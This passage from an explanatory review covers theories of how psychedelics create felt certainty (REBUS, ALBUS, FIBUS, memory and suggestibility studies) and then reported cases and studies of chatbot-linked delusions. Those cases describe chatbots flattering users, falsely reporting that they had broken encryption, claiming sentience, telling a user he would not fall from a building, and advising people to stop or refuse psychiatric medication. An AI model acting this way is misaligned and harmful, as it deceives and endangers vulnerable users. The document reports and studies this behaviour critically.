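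In the 2026 trial, volunteers who rated their "oceanic boundlessness" (a blissful sense of unity) higher on the day of the experience later reported a greater increase in their search for meaning. This feeling statistically accounted for psilocybin's effect on spirituality on day 8 but not on day 85.

Jylkkä and colleagues found a different pattern. In their survey, idealist beliefs correlated more strongly with psychological insight during a person's most meaningful trip (0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) than with its mystical features (0.06). They measured insight by asking what people had realised about their own goals and habits, and it is not clear why that should lead anyone to idealism.

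None of these measures isolates the feeling of insight. The mystical questionnaire combines the noetic quality with good mood, a sense of leaving time and space, and difficulty putting the experience into words. A better study would ask participants, during or just after the session, which claims had seemed revealed and how certain they felt of each, and then check whether those were the beliefs that lasted. The existing surveys neither show nor rule out that felt revelation changes metaphysical beliefs.

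### Wellbeing and suspicion

In the ceremony survey, people who moved further from physicalism also tended to have larger gains in wellbeing at four weeks and six months. A good experience could have caused both changes, or people who felt better may have found a spiritual outlook more attractive. Timmermann and colleagues raise the possibility that relief comes from holding rigid beliefs less tightly, whatever their content.

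They also report that depressed patients who responded to psilocybin changed their beliefs more than those who responded to escitalopram. The result would be the same if psilocybin shifted everyone's beliefs, including those of patients who stayed depressed, so it does not show that changing beliefs helps people recover. The estimated difference is also very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.17 to 1.26, which includes zero.

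In the survey by Jylkkä and colleagues, people who used psychedelics more often tended to be more idealist, and idealists tended to report greater wellbeing. This indirect link between psychedelic use and wellbeing was tiny (0.019), and there was no direct link. Since everyone answered only once, it is also possible that idealists are more drawn to psychedelics. Cheung and Yaden's *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* (2024) describes the changes in belief after psychedelic therapy as often relatively small. It also cites the philosopher Chris Letheby's argument that such changes are a side effect of the therapy, not the reason it works.

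*Alternative beliefs in psychedelic drug users* (Lebedev, Acar and colleagues, 2023) compared beliefs about politics and facts in 233 people who had used psychedelics and 159 who had not. Users scored somewhat higher on a conspiracy questionnaire (52 against 46 out of 100, d = 0.28) and were more likely to think that politics shapes what counts as a fact, but they were not more likely to trust their gut over evidence. The clearest difference was in agreement that secret organisations influence political decisions. The groups did not differ significantly on a statement about hidden connections between unrelated events, which is closer to paranoid thinking. The survey cannot show whether psychedelics make people suspicious of authority or whether suspicious people are more willing to take illegal drugs.

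Such comparisons can be misleading. *Prediction of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder and thought disturbance symptoms*, a prospective survey from 2025, found that people who had used psychedelics more often in their lives scored slightly higher at the start on a questionnaire about delusion-like ideas (a correlation of 0.11). But after participants had a new psychedelic experience, their average score fell within two weeks and was still lower after four. People may tick fewer odd statements the second time they see them, so the drop doesn't prove that psychedelics protect against delusions. It is still evidence against the idea that a typical psychedelic experience makes people more prone to delusions, at least over the following month.

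## How could a drug produce certainty without evidence?

Most theories of how psychedelics change beliefs assume that the brain combines its expectations with incoming information and weights each by its precision. Precision is the inverse of variance, so an estimate with a narrow spread has high precision. *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019) treats precision as roughly equivalent to felt confidence.

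### Precision in numbers

Imagine a woman's view of the universe as a point on a line, where 0 means that the universe has no mind and 1 means that it is fully conscious. Before a psychedelic session, her view is at 0 with a precision of 4. During the session she has a vision that points to 1. A vision is weak evidence about the universe, so suppose it deserves a precision of 1. The standard way to combine the two is a weighted average:

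new estimate = (prior precision × prior + evidence precision × evidence) ÷ (prior precision + evidence precision)

This gives (4 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5, or 0.2. The precision of her new belief is the sum of the two precisions, which is 5. The table shows what happens when a drug changes the weights.

| | Precision of prior (at 0) | Precision of vision (at 1) | New estimate | Total precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
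| No change | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Looser prior | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Looser prior, overweighted vision | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Same prior, overweighted vision | 4 | 9 | 0.69 | 13 |
| Stronger prior | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Loosening the prior alone makes her belief easier to change. It moves her halfway to believing that the universe is conscious, but leaves her less certain than when she started, with a precision of 2 instead of 4. She becomes confident of something new only if the vision also gets more weight than it deserves. In the third row, where both happen, she ends up at 0.9 with a precision of 10, although her evidence justified only 0.2 with a precision of 5. Overweighting the vision can produce a confident new belief even if the old one never loosened, as in the fourth row.

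### Relaxed beliefs

Carhart-Harris and Friston built their theory, REBUS ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"), around the looser prior. In this theory, the brain has a layered model of the world. Higher levels send predictions down, and lower levels send back prediction errors, the differences between those predictions and the input that arrived. Psychedelics stimulate 5-HT2A receptors on cells deep in the cortex that probably carry the predictions. This makes the predictions less precise, especially at the top level, where the brain represents the self. Errors that would normally be too weak to matter can then reach the top and change what the person believes.

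The theory also explains how confidence might return. Carhart-Harris and Friston compare a session to annealing, in which a metalworker heats metal so that its structure can rearrange and then lets it cool. As the drug wears off, beliefs become stable again, possibly in a new form. In the example, the woman's view might stay at 0.5 while its precision returned to 4, even though she had learned nothing more.

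REBUS has more trouble explaining certainty during the session itself, which is when people report the noetic quality. Loosening the prior lowers total precision, so the person having the vision should feel less sure overall, even if the vision seems more compelling relative to everything else because its share of the total weight rises from a fifth to a half. Carhart-Harris and Friston list anxiety and uncertainty among the effects they want to explain, but they also list insight and delusional thinking.

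Most of the support for REBUS comes from brain recordings. *Pattern breaking*, a review of this research, cites findings that brain activity becomes more varied under psychedelics and that higher brain regions have less influence over lower ones. These findings fit the theory, but a "belief" in such models can be any expectation the brain has, including where the edge of a table will be, so the findings do not show that someone has become less sure of a philosophical view such as materialism.

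### Strengthened beliefs

In *On the varieties of conscious experiences*, Safron, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that psychedelics must strengthen some beliefs. People on psychedelics see meaningful patterns in random noise and hallucinate, as if their expectations were overriding their senses. If the drugs only weakened expectations, the senses would have more influence and people should see the world more accurately. Safron and colleagues call this strengthening SEBUS ("strengthened beliefs under psychedelics") and think it also explains the noetic quality. Their broader theory, ALBUS ("altered beliefs under psychedelics"), allows for both strengthening and relaxation.

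In one proposal, the effect on beliefs depends partly on dose. Low to moderate stimulation of the 5-HT2A receptor would help groups of neurons fire together, strengthening the beliefs they encode. Very high stimulation would disrupt this coordination and weaken those beliefs. The drug might also dampen prediction errors, the brain's signals that sensory input doesn't match what it expected, so sensory evidence would be less likely to correct a strengthened belief.

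In the last row of the table, the woman becomes much surer of roughly what she thought before, which is not a conversion. For her to become certain of a conscious universe, her old view would have to relax while the new idea grew stronger. ALBUS allows for this, and it could happen within one session. Safron and colleagues point out that drug levels are lower at the beginning and end of a high-dose session than at its peak, so an old belief might relax at the peak and a new one strengthen as the drug wears off.

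Timmermann and colleagues saw hints of both processes in their ceremony survey. They interpret the general move away from materialism through REBUS, but they report signs of "hardening" in panpsychist and some dualist beliefs. These signs don't settle the dispute, because REBUS also allows beliefs to become firm again afterwards.

The weakness of ALBUS is that it could fit almost any result after the fact, because whether a belief relaxes or strengthens can depend on the drug, the dose, the part of the brain, the person and the setting. Its claim about dose is easier to test, but Safron and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is missing. Most of the relevant animal studies raise the dose until the animals show behaviour such as head twitches, which reveals little about what smaller doses do. *Computational spirits*, which uses ALBUS to explain why people on psychedelics meet spirits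 and other beings, also acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how particular expectations become stronger.

### A test with eleven people

*From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)* (Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues, 2025) tested whether psilocybin makes people less confident in their beliefs. Eleven healthy volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic each named four beliefs: a negative and a positive one about themselves, a negative one about someone they disliked, and a positive one about someone they loved. They rated how certain they were of each from 0 to 100. They took 1 mg of psilocybin, then 25 mg four weeks later, without knowing the dose either time. These are the average ratings for the larger dose.

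| Belief | Day before | About 4.5 hours after dose | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, about self | 72 | 57 | 50 |
| Positive, about self | 84 | 76 | 89 |
| Negative, about another person | 78 | 69 | 79 |
| Positive, about another person | 97 | 97 | 93 |

Confidence in the negative self-beliefs was significantly lower after four weeks, but the drop on the day of the session was not significant. So the study did not clearly show the initial loosening that REBUS predicts. The volunteers rated their confidence that day only after the drug's effects had largely faded, so the researchers may have missed a larger drop at the peak. Confidence in positive self-beliefs was significantly higher at four weeks than before the dose, although the overall test across the three time points was not significant.

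The volunteers whose confidence in their negative self-belief had fallen most at four weeks also tended to gain the most in wellbeing (a correlation of −0.87). According to the paper's abstract, psilocybin improved wellbeing by reducing this confidence. However, the analysis is correlational, and people who feel better for some other reason may also think better of themselves. With 11 people and many comparisons, even a correlation this strong could shrink in a larger study. Everyone also received the 25 mg dose second, so its effects cannot be fully separated from those of time and repeated questioning.

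The ratings are also hard to translate into precision. Someone who becomes unsure whether she is a failure will give that belief a lower number, but so will someone who becomes certain that she is not. Only the first person has lost precision, since the second has changed her mind and may be more confident than before. A better questionnaire would ask separately what people think and how sure they are.

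Relaxation alone also doesn't explain why negative self-beliefs weakened while positive ones grew stronger. In *These aren't the beliefs you're looking for*, Blaise (2026) similarly objects to theories that explain psychedelic therapy through changes in belief without considering emotion. Zeifman and colleagues suggest that the comfortable, supportive setting contributed, and they accept that ALBUS could also explain their results. None of the four beliefs was metaphysical, and the researchers did not record any new beliefs people formed during the session, so the study provides little evidence about how someone becomes certain of a revelation.

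### How false insights might form

*An Integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics* (McGovern, Grimmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the theory that deals most directly with this problem, known as FIBUS. It uses the feeling of insight to explain why a new idea gets too much weight. Some of the researchers who developed FIBUS also worked on the anagram experiments and the ceremony survey.

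According to McGovern and colleagues' summary in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2024), psychedelics first make it harder for people to interpret what they sense. As the brain searches for new interpretations, feelings of insight and the noetic quality increase. These feelings make some ideas seem worth believing, whether or not they are true. Afterwards, people may remember few details of the session but still be very confident in what it seemed to reveal.

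In this account, psychedelics loosen existing beliefs by acting on serotonin receptors, and dopamine, another of the brain's chemical messengers, then signals how much confidence to place in a new idea. In the numerical example, serotonin would account for the prior's fall from 4 to 1, and dopamine for the vision's rise from 1 to 9. McGovern and colleagues predict that people on psychedelics will have more insights, and find them more convincing, when their brains release more dopamine. They suggest testing this with brain scans.

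Reviewers found weaknesses in the theory. One argued that the feeling of insight should correspond to the confident belief a person arrives at, not to the surprise that comes before it. McGovern and colleagues replied that a scientist can have a eureka moment and still wait for a test before changing her mind, but they conceded that insight might not fit their mathematical framework perfectly. The same reviewer noted that choosing between rival models of the world is mathematically different from averaging two points on a line, so the example with the vision is only a rough picture of a sudden insight.

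Another reviewer, Hartmut Blank, doubted that such a general theory could be proved wrong. In response, McGovern and colleagues added specific predictions, including that people will have more false insights on a psychedelic than when sober. The theory also has some support from a computer simulation in *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, where a pattern resembling sudden insight appeared only when the program could simplify its own model of the task. This shows that the proposed mechanism can work in a program, but not that psychedelics trigger it in people.

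### Memory and familiarity

McGovern and colleagues also describe a route to false beliefs that does not depend on REBUS. It involves two kinds of memory. Recollection is remembering details, such as where something happened, and familiarity is the sense of having met something before. Recollection depends on the hippocampus, deep in the brain, while familiarity relies more on the cortex. According to Medical Xpress (2023), Manoj Doss and colleagues analyzed ten datasets and found that psilocybin and MDMA made it harder to form detailed memories but could make it easier to form memories based on familiarity. A person might therefore leave a session with a strong sense of knowing something but little memory of why it had seemed true.

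*Psilocybin and 2C-B at Encoding Distort Episodic Familiarity*, by Doss and colleagues, tested this more directly. Twenty people who had used psychedelics before took a placebo, 15 mg of psilocybin and 20 mg of 2C-B, a synthetic psychedelic, in separate sessions and random order. About three hours after each dose, they looked at labelled pictures. The next day they looked at old and new pictures and said whether they remembered seeing each one or just knew that they had. After either drug, they felt that they knew pictures they had never seen, especially emotional ones, more often than after the placebo, according to *Scientists reveal a weird effect of psychedelics on memory* (Dolan, 2024).

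Doss suggests that psychedelics may increase fluency, the ease with which the brain processes information. Repeating a statement makes it easier to process and can make it seem truer, so a drug that increased fluency might make people's own ideas seem true. Doss told Dolan in 2024 that he was about to test this idea. The picture experiment did not test it, because participants judged whether they had seen an image, not whether an idea was correct, and they did so a day after taking the drug.

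The link between false familiarity and false insight is still plausible. In the anagram experiments with sober people, Grimmer and colleagues found that false insights about a trap word tended to come with false memories of seeing it. But the drug evidence is mixed. *Ayahuasca enhances the formation of hippocampal-dependent episodic memory* found no effect on susceptibility to false memories, although it was an observational study of experienced users, who may react differently from beginners.

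No published experiment appears to have measured false insights in people on a psychedelic. The closest experiment on insight recorded the stages of people's creative work while they painted. PsyPost's *Psychedelics may not boost creativity as widely believed, new study suggests* reports that people who had taken DMT with harmine, another compound found in ayahuasca, moved less often from letting an idea develop to having an insight. This fits poorly with the idea that psychedelics produce more insights, but a painting has no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether any insights were false.

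Researchers could give people the trap anagrams after several different doses of psilocybin and after a placebo, then compare the number of false insights. They would need to count wrong answers with and without an aha separately, because a drug that only made people worse at anagrams would also raise the number of false insights.

### Changed standards of evidence

A person who had a false insight during a session could still examine it the next day and reject it. *Therapeutic benefit versus epistemic risk* (Borkel, Rojas-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) suggests that psychedelics may also change the standards people use to judge an insight. These standards, which the paper calls "epistemic criteria", include evidence, reason, authority, revelation, faith, intuition and emotion. Someone who used to rely mostly on evidence might start to give revelation more weight, perhaps without noticing.

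Borkel and colleagues illustrate the risk with a hypothetical patient who has an experience like an alien abduction during psychedelic therapy. He begins to trust revelation more as a source of knowledge and adopts paranormal beliefs. He comes into conflict with the people around him over these beliefs and eventually assaults a loved one in one such argument. They ask whether the therapy had already harmed him when his standards for knowledge changed, long before the violence.

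In the numerical example, this would mean that the woman gave a precision of 9 to visions in general, not just to the one she had. She might then accept later dreams and coincidences just as readily, even when sober. The hypothesis therefore predicts that, besides gaining a new belief, people will judge other claims differently, including claims that never came up in the session.

Borkel and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Lebedev and colleagues found that psychedelic users were no more likely than others to trust their gut over evidence. This counts slightly against the hypothesis, but trusting one's gut is not quite the same as trusting a revelation. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by asking people, before a session and again months later, how they would settle several disputed questions and which sources they would trust.

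### The influence of other people

If a drug loosens beliefs, it may also make people more easily influenced by what others tell them. Carhart-Harris and Friston list heightened suggestibility among the effects that REBUS should explain. The evidence in the first two rows of the table could just as well be a guide's remark that everything is conscious. The remark has a precision of 1 in both rows, but it moves the woman's belief to 0.2 when her prior is intact and to 0.5 when it is loose, so the guide can influence her more without being any more persuasive than usual.

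Borkel and colleagues warn that therapists and shamans can impose their own interpretations on people in this state. The risk can begin before the session. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* gives the example of a woman with a scar on her hand who has the insight that her late mother burned her with a cigarette when she was a baby. If her therapist has told her beforehand that everything she sees will be "the Truth", she may find it hard to treat the insight as only a possibility. Some apparent memories are easier to doubt. *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* notes that people have also reported remembering their own births, and even past lives.

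Heightened suggestibility could explain where the content of a new belief comes from, but not necessarily why the belief lasts. Someone may readily picture what a guide describes and stop believing it the next day. The ceremony survey found a link between emotional synchrony and belief change, which is consistent with social influence but does not prove it. To test whether suggestions become lasting beliefs, researchers could give people either a psychedelic or a placebo, randomly assign them to hear different harmless suggestions during the session, and ask them a month later what they believed and how sure they were.

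## What happened in the reported cases of chatbot-related delusion?

A guide's remark may influence a person more when a drug has loosened their beliefs. Someone who talks with a chatbot all day can receive thousands of encouraging remarks in a few weeks, and some people have formed beliefs during such conversations as sweeping as any from a psychedelic session. Chat logs record what these people asked and how the chatbot answered, so researchers rely less on memory than in most psychedelic surveys. But researchers can't tell from a log what the person would have believed without the chatbot.

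### Allan Brooks and chronoarithmics

On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT about the number. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) quotes much of the conversation. Brooks wrote that mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He also suggested that geometry measures only still frames of a moving picture. ChatGPT's reply, 36 messages after his first question, was "You've just pierced the veil."

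The sense of discovery first appears here, in words that ChatGPT supplied. Brooks was flattered but doubtful. He asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he pointed out that he had never finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education.

Over the next few days, Brooks and ChatGPT, which he named Lawrence, built a theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers gain new properties over time. ChatGPT suggested applying it to cryptography, then told him that it had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments. It urged Brooks to write to security agencies in Canada and the United States, and he did, but almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him that this was because his findings were so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him. He began checking the street for a black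 van.

*Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times article syndicated by DT Next, analysed Brooks's chat log of more than 3,000 pages. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words in three weeks and received more than a million in reply. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. The mathematician Terence Tao told the Times that the theory blurred technical terms with looser meanings of the same words. The chatbot's programs made little progress in breaking real encryption, but it reported success, and Brooks didn't know enough to notice. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, later ran some of the company's own safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. According to Milton, the tools flagged unwavering agreement in 86% of the chatbot's messages and flattery about Brooks's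 uniqueness in 91%.

Brooks also consulted a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, twice. The first time, he asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, his mind would be "almost unprecedented in human history". On 24 May he asked more neutrally how likely such a discovery was to be wrong, and Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's replies into the other, and by the end he no longer believed in the theory.

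Gemini probably gave the better answer because it received the whole story at once, in a new conversation. When the reporters gave Gemini and a third chatbot, Claude, excerpts from the middle of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had.

Clinicians disagree about Brooks's condition. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the log, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features": he was sleeping and eating little, talking to the chatbot for hours and expecting to change the world. She also thought his cannabis use was significant, because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. His therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional, but Brooks started seeing the therapist only in July, after he had given up the belief.

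The DSM-5 defines a delusion as a belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. Brooks dismissed his brother's warning that he seemed manic, but he kept testing the theory and gave it up when he got a clear answer against it. Several friends were excited by it too, including Louis, his best friend of 20 years, who told the reporters he had been a little jealous. Mania and cannabis may explain why Brooks, unlike his friends, stayed up all night over the theory, but they don't explain why his friends found it believable.

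Brooks grew more confident through repeated rounds of doubt and reassurance. Neither account describes a single moment when the theory suddenly seemed true.

### Eugene Torres and the false universe

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice until May 2025, when he asked it about the theory that we live in a computer simulation. The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) describes the week that followed. ChatGPT asked whether he had ever felt that reality had "glitched". Torres, who had just been through a difficult breakup, answered that he hadn't really, but that he did sense a wrongness about the world. Soon the chatbot was telling him, "You're waking up," and calling him one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within.

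Torres came to believe that he could escape the false universe by unplugging his mind from it. He told ChatGPT which drugs he was taking and asked what to do. It advised him to stop his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see other people as little as possible. He did all of this and chatted with it for up to 16 hours a day. When he asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he completely believed he could, ChatGPT replied that he would not fall.

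Torres began to doubt the belief when he needed $20 to renew his subscription and none of the chatbot's suggestions for raising the money worked. When he demanded the truth, ChatGPT responded that it had manipulated him, had done the same to 12 other people, and was now undergoing a "moral reformation". Torres believed this too. When the article appeared in June, he thought he was in contact with a sentient AI and had to stop OpenAI from removing its morality.

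The article opens with Torres's statement that ChatGPT distorted his sense of reality. Gruber (2025) objects that the reporting contains plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed his delusions and "zero evidence" that it caused them. The order of events partly answers this objection, because Torres said at the start that he had not experienced glitches in reality, and ChatGPT then introduced the Breakers. The chatbot therefore supplied at least some of what he came to believe. But Gruber is right that Torres might have become delusional anyway. He was in distress and already taking ketamine, which can make the world seem unreal. He and his mother reported no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality, but nobody had examined him beforehand. The larger dose of ketamine and the sudden loss of his usual medication came after the belief had formed, so they can't explain how it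 began, though they may well have made it worse.

### Ms. A and her brother

The third case comes from psychiatrists who treated the patient and reviewed her chat logs. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD but no history of psychosis or mania. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had worked with language models and understood how they function, but she had never used a chatbot.

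Ms. A. started using ChatGPT after losing 36 hours of sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". Over another sleepless night she gave the chatbot more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more certain, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

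In this case the person introduced the idea of a hidden truth, and the chatbot encouraged her search for it. Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking rapidly and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. After a week of treatment, including antipsychotic drugs, her delusions had gone.

Three months later she became psychotic again. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the methylphenidate, she had slept badly while travelling, and she was again having long conversations with ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, a newer model she found "much harder to manipulate". She again believed she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone.

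Pierre and colleagues give arguments for and against the chatbot having contributed to Ms. A's delusions. The second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement, which suggests that its part in the first may have been coincidental. But ChatGPT replied to Ms. A, unlike the television broadcasts in which people with psychosis sometimes find personal messages, and the psychiatrists conclude that it "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role". The relapse is weaker evidence for coincidence than it seems, because she already had the belief about her brother to return to. Still, poor sleep, a stimulant and heavy chatbot use were all present in both episodes, so her case can't show how much each contributed.

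### What 19 chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Nine of the logs involved a supposed scientific discovery, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One of the users died by suicide.

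The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do. They found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. Of the chatbots' messages, 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, as when a chatbot called an idea the kind of thing that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP", and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. A message could count as both. The sentience code covers claims to be conscious and expressions of feeling, such as "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul".

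There were too many messages to code by hand, so a language model did most of the coding. The researchers gave it each message with the three before it, and it scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of seven or more counted as a match. To check the model's coding, the researchers took ten messages it had matched and ten chosen at random for each code, 560 in all, and three people judged each one without seeing the model's answer. The model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of them. Kappa, a stricter measure, is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.57 between the model and the human majority, and 0.61 among the humans. For the code covering chatbots that misrepresent their abilities, the model's kappa was only 0.08.

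Such errors can change the percentages considerably. For example, a model that caught 80% of delusional messages and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would flag 15.5% of all messages when only about 8% were delusional. Those error rates are hypothetical, but the model did raise false alarms. Two researchers read all 133 messages it had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed 82. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for finding messages for people to read. The paper also gives two different totals for sycophantic chatbot messages, more than 70% and more than 80%. Both totals include replies that mostly restate what the user has said, which a good listener also does.

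The study could not show how common these conversations are, even with perfect coding, because the researchers recruited people, many of them through a support group, who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. They also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so all 19 logs in the study contain delusional thinking.

The study also cannot establish a cause, because it has no comparison group of people who chatted just as much, about equally ambitious ideas, without becoming delusional. If those people's logs contained as much flattery, it would be hard to blame flattery alone for what happened to the 19 users. If they contained less, the reason could still be that people who announce world-changing discoveries get grander replies. Conversations continued more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest as after messages that did not, and they also tended to continue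 longer after grand praise. Affection and praise may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may invite both. In a separate study from about the same time, the researchers ask whether the user or the chatbot tends to drive delusional beliefs.

### Illness, drugs and lost sleep

In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González quotes Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who described Ms. A, on how chatbot use and psychosis might be related. Heavy use may be a symptom. Sarma compares it to a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, though the showers don't cause the mania. Chatting might instead trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it might cause an illness that would have developed anyway to start sooner or become more severe.

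Published cases fit each of these possibilities. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He had already been diagnosed with first-episode psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, so the chatbot cannot have started his illness, although it may have slowed his recovery.

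*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who went to hospital with mania. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, beginning three months earlier. When she had asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral infection, and she regularly drank caffeinated energy drinks. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder. She recalled staying up at night for five hours talking to the chatbot. Loss of sleep can help to bring on mania, so the chatbot might have harmed her partly by keeping her awake, which a video game could also have done.

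Drug use complicates other cases. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports psychosis linked to AI together with substance-induced psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours in six nights and turned to ChatGPT for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". When he asked whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". It advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but after he reached hospital it played down the possibility that he was manic and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed.

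Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The chatbot's effect on his treatment is clearer, because he cited its advice when he turned down the medication in the emergency department. He later told the psychiatrists that another language model, given the same prompt, had suggested he speak to a doctor.

A few cases have no such obvious alternative explanation. In 2025, a Danish student in his twenties became manic during eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use and believed that he could help protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and used no drugs, and his smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night. He was under strain, with serious illness in the family and a thesis to finish, and a first manic episode can occur in someone with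 no known history. Even so, his case is harder than Ms. A's to explain without the chatbot.

### How many people?

The first collections of cases came from the news. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London examined 17 media reports, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. The delusions fell into three groups: spiritual or messianic missions, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic attachment. Journalists choose striking stories and rarely have access to medical records, so these reports show what such beliefs can be about but not how often they occur or who is at risk.

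Clinical records avoid some of that selection. Danish researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, and in 11 of these the main problem was delusions. In Aarhus University's *New research*, project leader Søren Dinesen Østergaard calls this "only the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only cases that clinicians had written down. Such notes have become more common, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

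*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, covering December 2022 to April 2026. It identified 73 patients with psychosis whose records mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis", and thought the AI had mainly amplified distorted ideas in 18 of those 28. Another 28 of the 73 patients had delusions about AI but no record of talking to an AI, so a delusion about AI is poor evidence that a chatbot helped to produce it.

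Seventeen of those 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other groups. Chatbots might be triggering psychosis in vulnerable people. But people in the early stages of psychosis may also turn to chatbots because they have urgent questions about strange experiences and nobody else to ask at night. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which would make a chatbot's agreement more persuasive. Both explanations could be true, and admission records can seldom show which process came first. Most of the Vanderbilt cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, but by then more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of the problem.

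The largest figure is OpenAI's estimate, cited by Shah and Morrin, that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The estimate relies on automated analysis of conversations and counts everyone who shows these signs, whether or not the chatbot contributed. Schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are psychotic for other reasons. By coincidence, the 38 Danish patients also make up 0.07% of their group, but that is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes mentioned apparent harm.

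So many people now use chatbots that much of the overlap between chatbot use and psychosis must be coincidental. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents had used them for mental health. If a quarter of all adults have done so, about a quarter of people entering a first psychotic episode would probably have done so too, even if chatbots were harmless. These case series can't show whether chatbots raise the risk, because none of them follows heavy and light users who were alike in illness, drug use and sleep at the start and compares how many in each group became psychotic.

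### The trouble with "AI psychosis"

The term "AI psychosis" affects which cases researchers count. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) object that people apply it to new illnesses, old illnesses that got worse, and love affairs with chatbots. One definition they criticise includes any psychiatric symptom that begins or worsens after intense AI use. Under that definition, someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after long chats would have "AI psychosis", even if she knew her worries were excessive.

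They also doubt that the condition is new, and draw on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. A person can remember, imagine or hallucinate the same white mouse. Similarly, the belief that neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment. Grandiose, persecutory and romantic delusions long predate chatbots, and a shared focus on AI does not make them a single disorder. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

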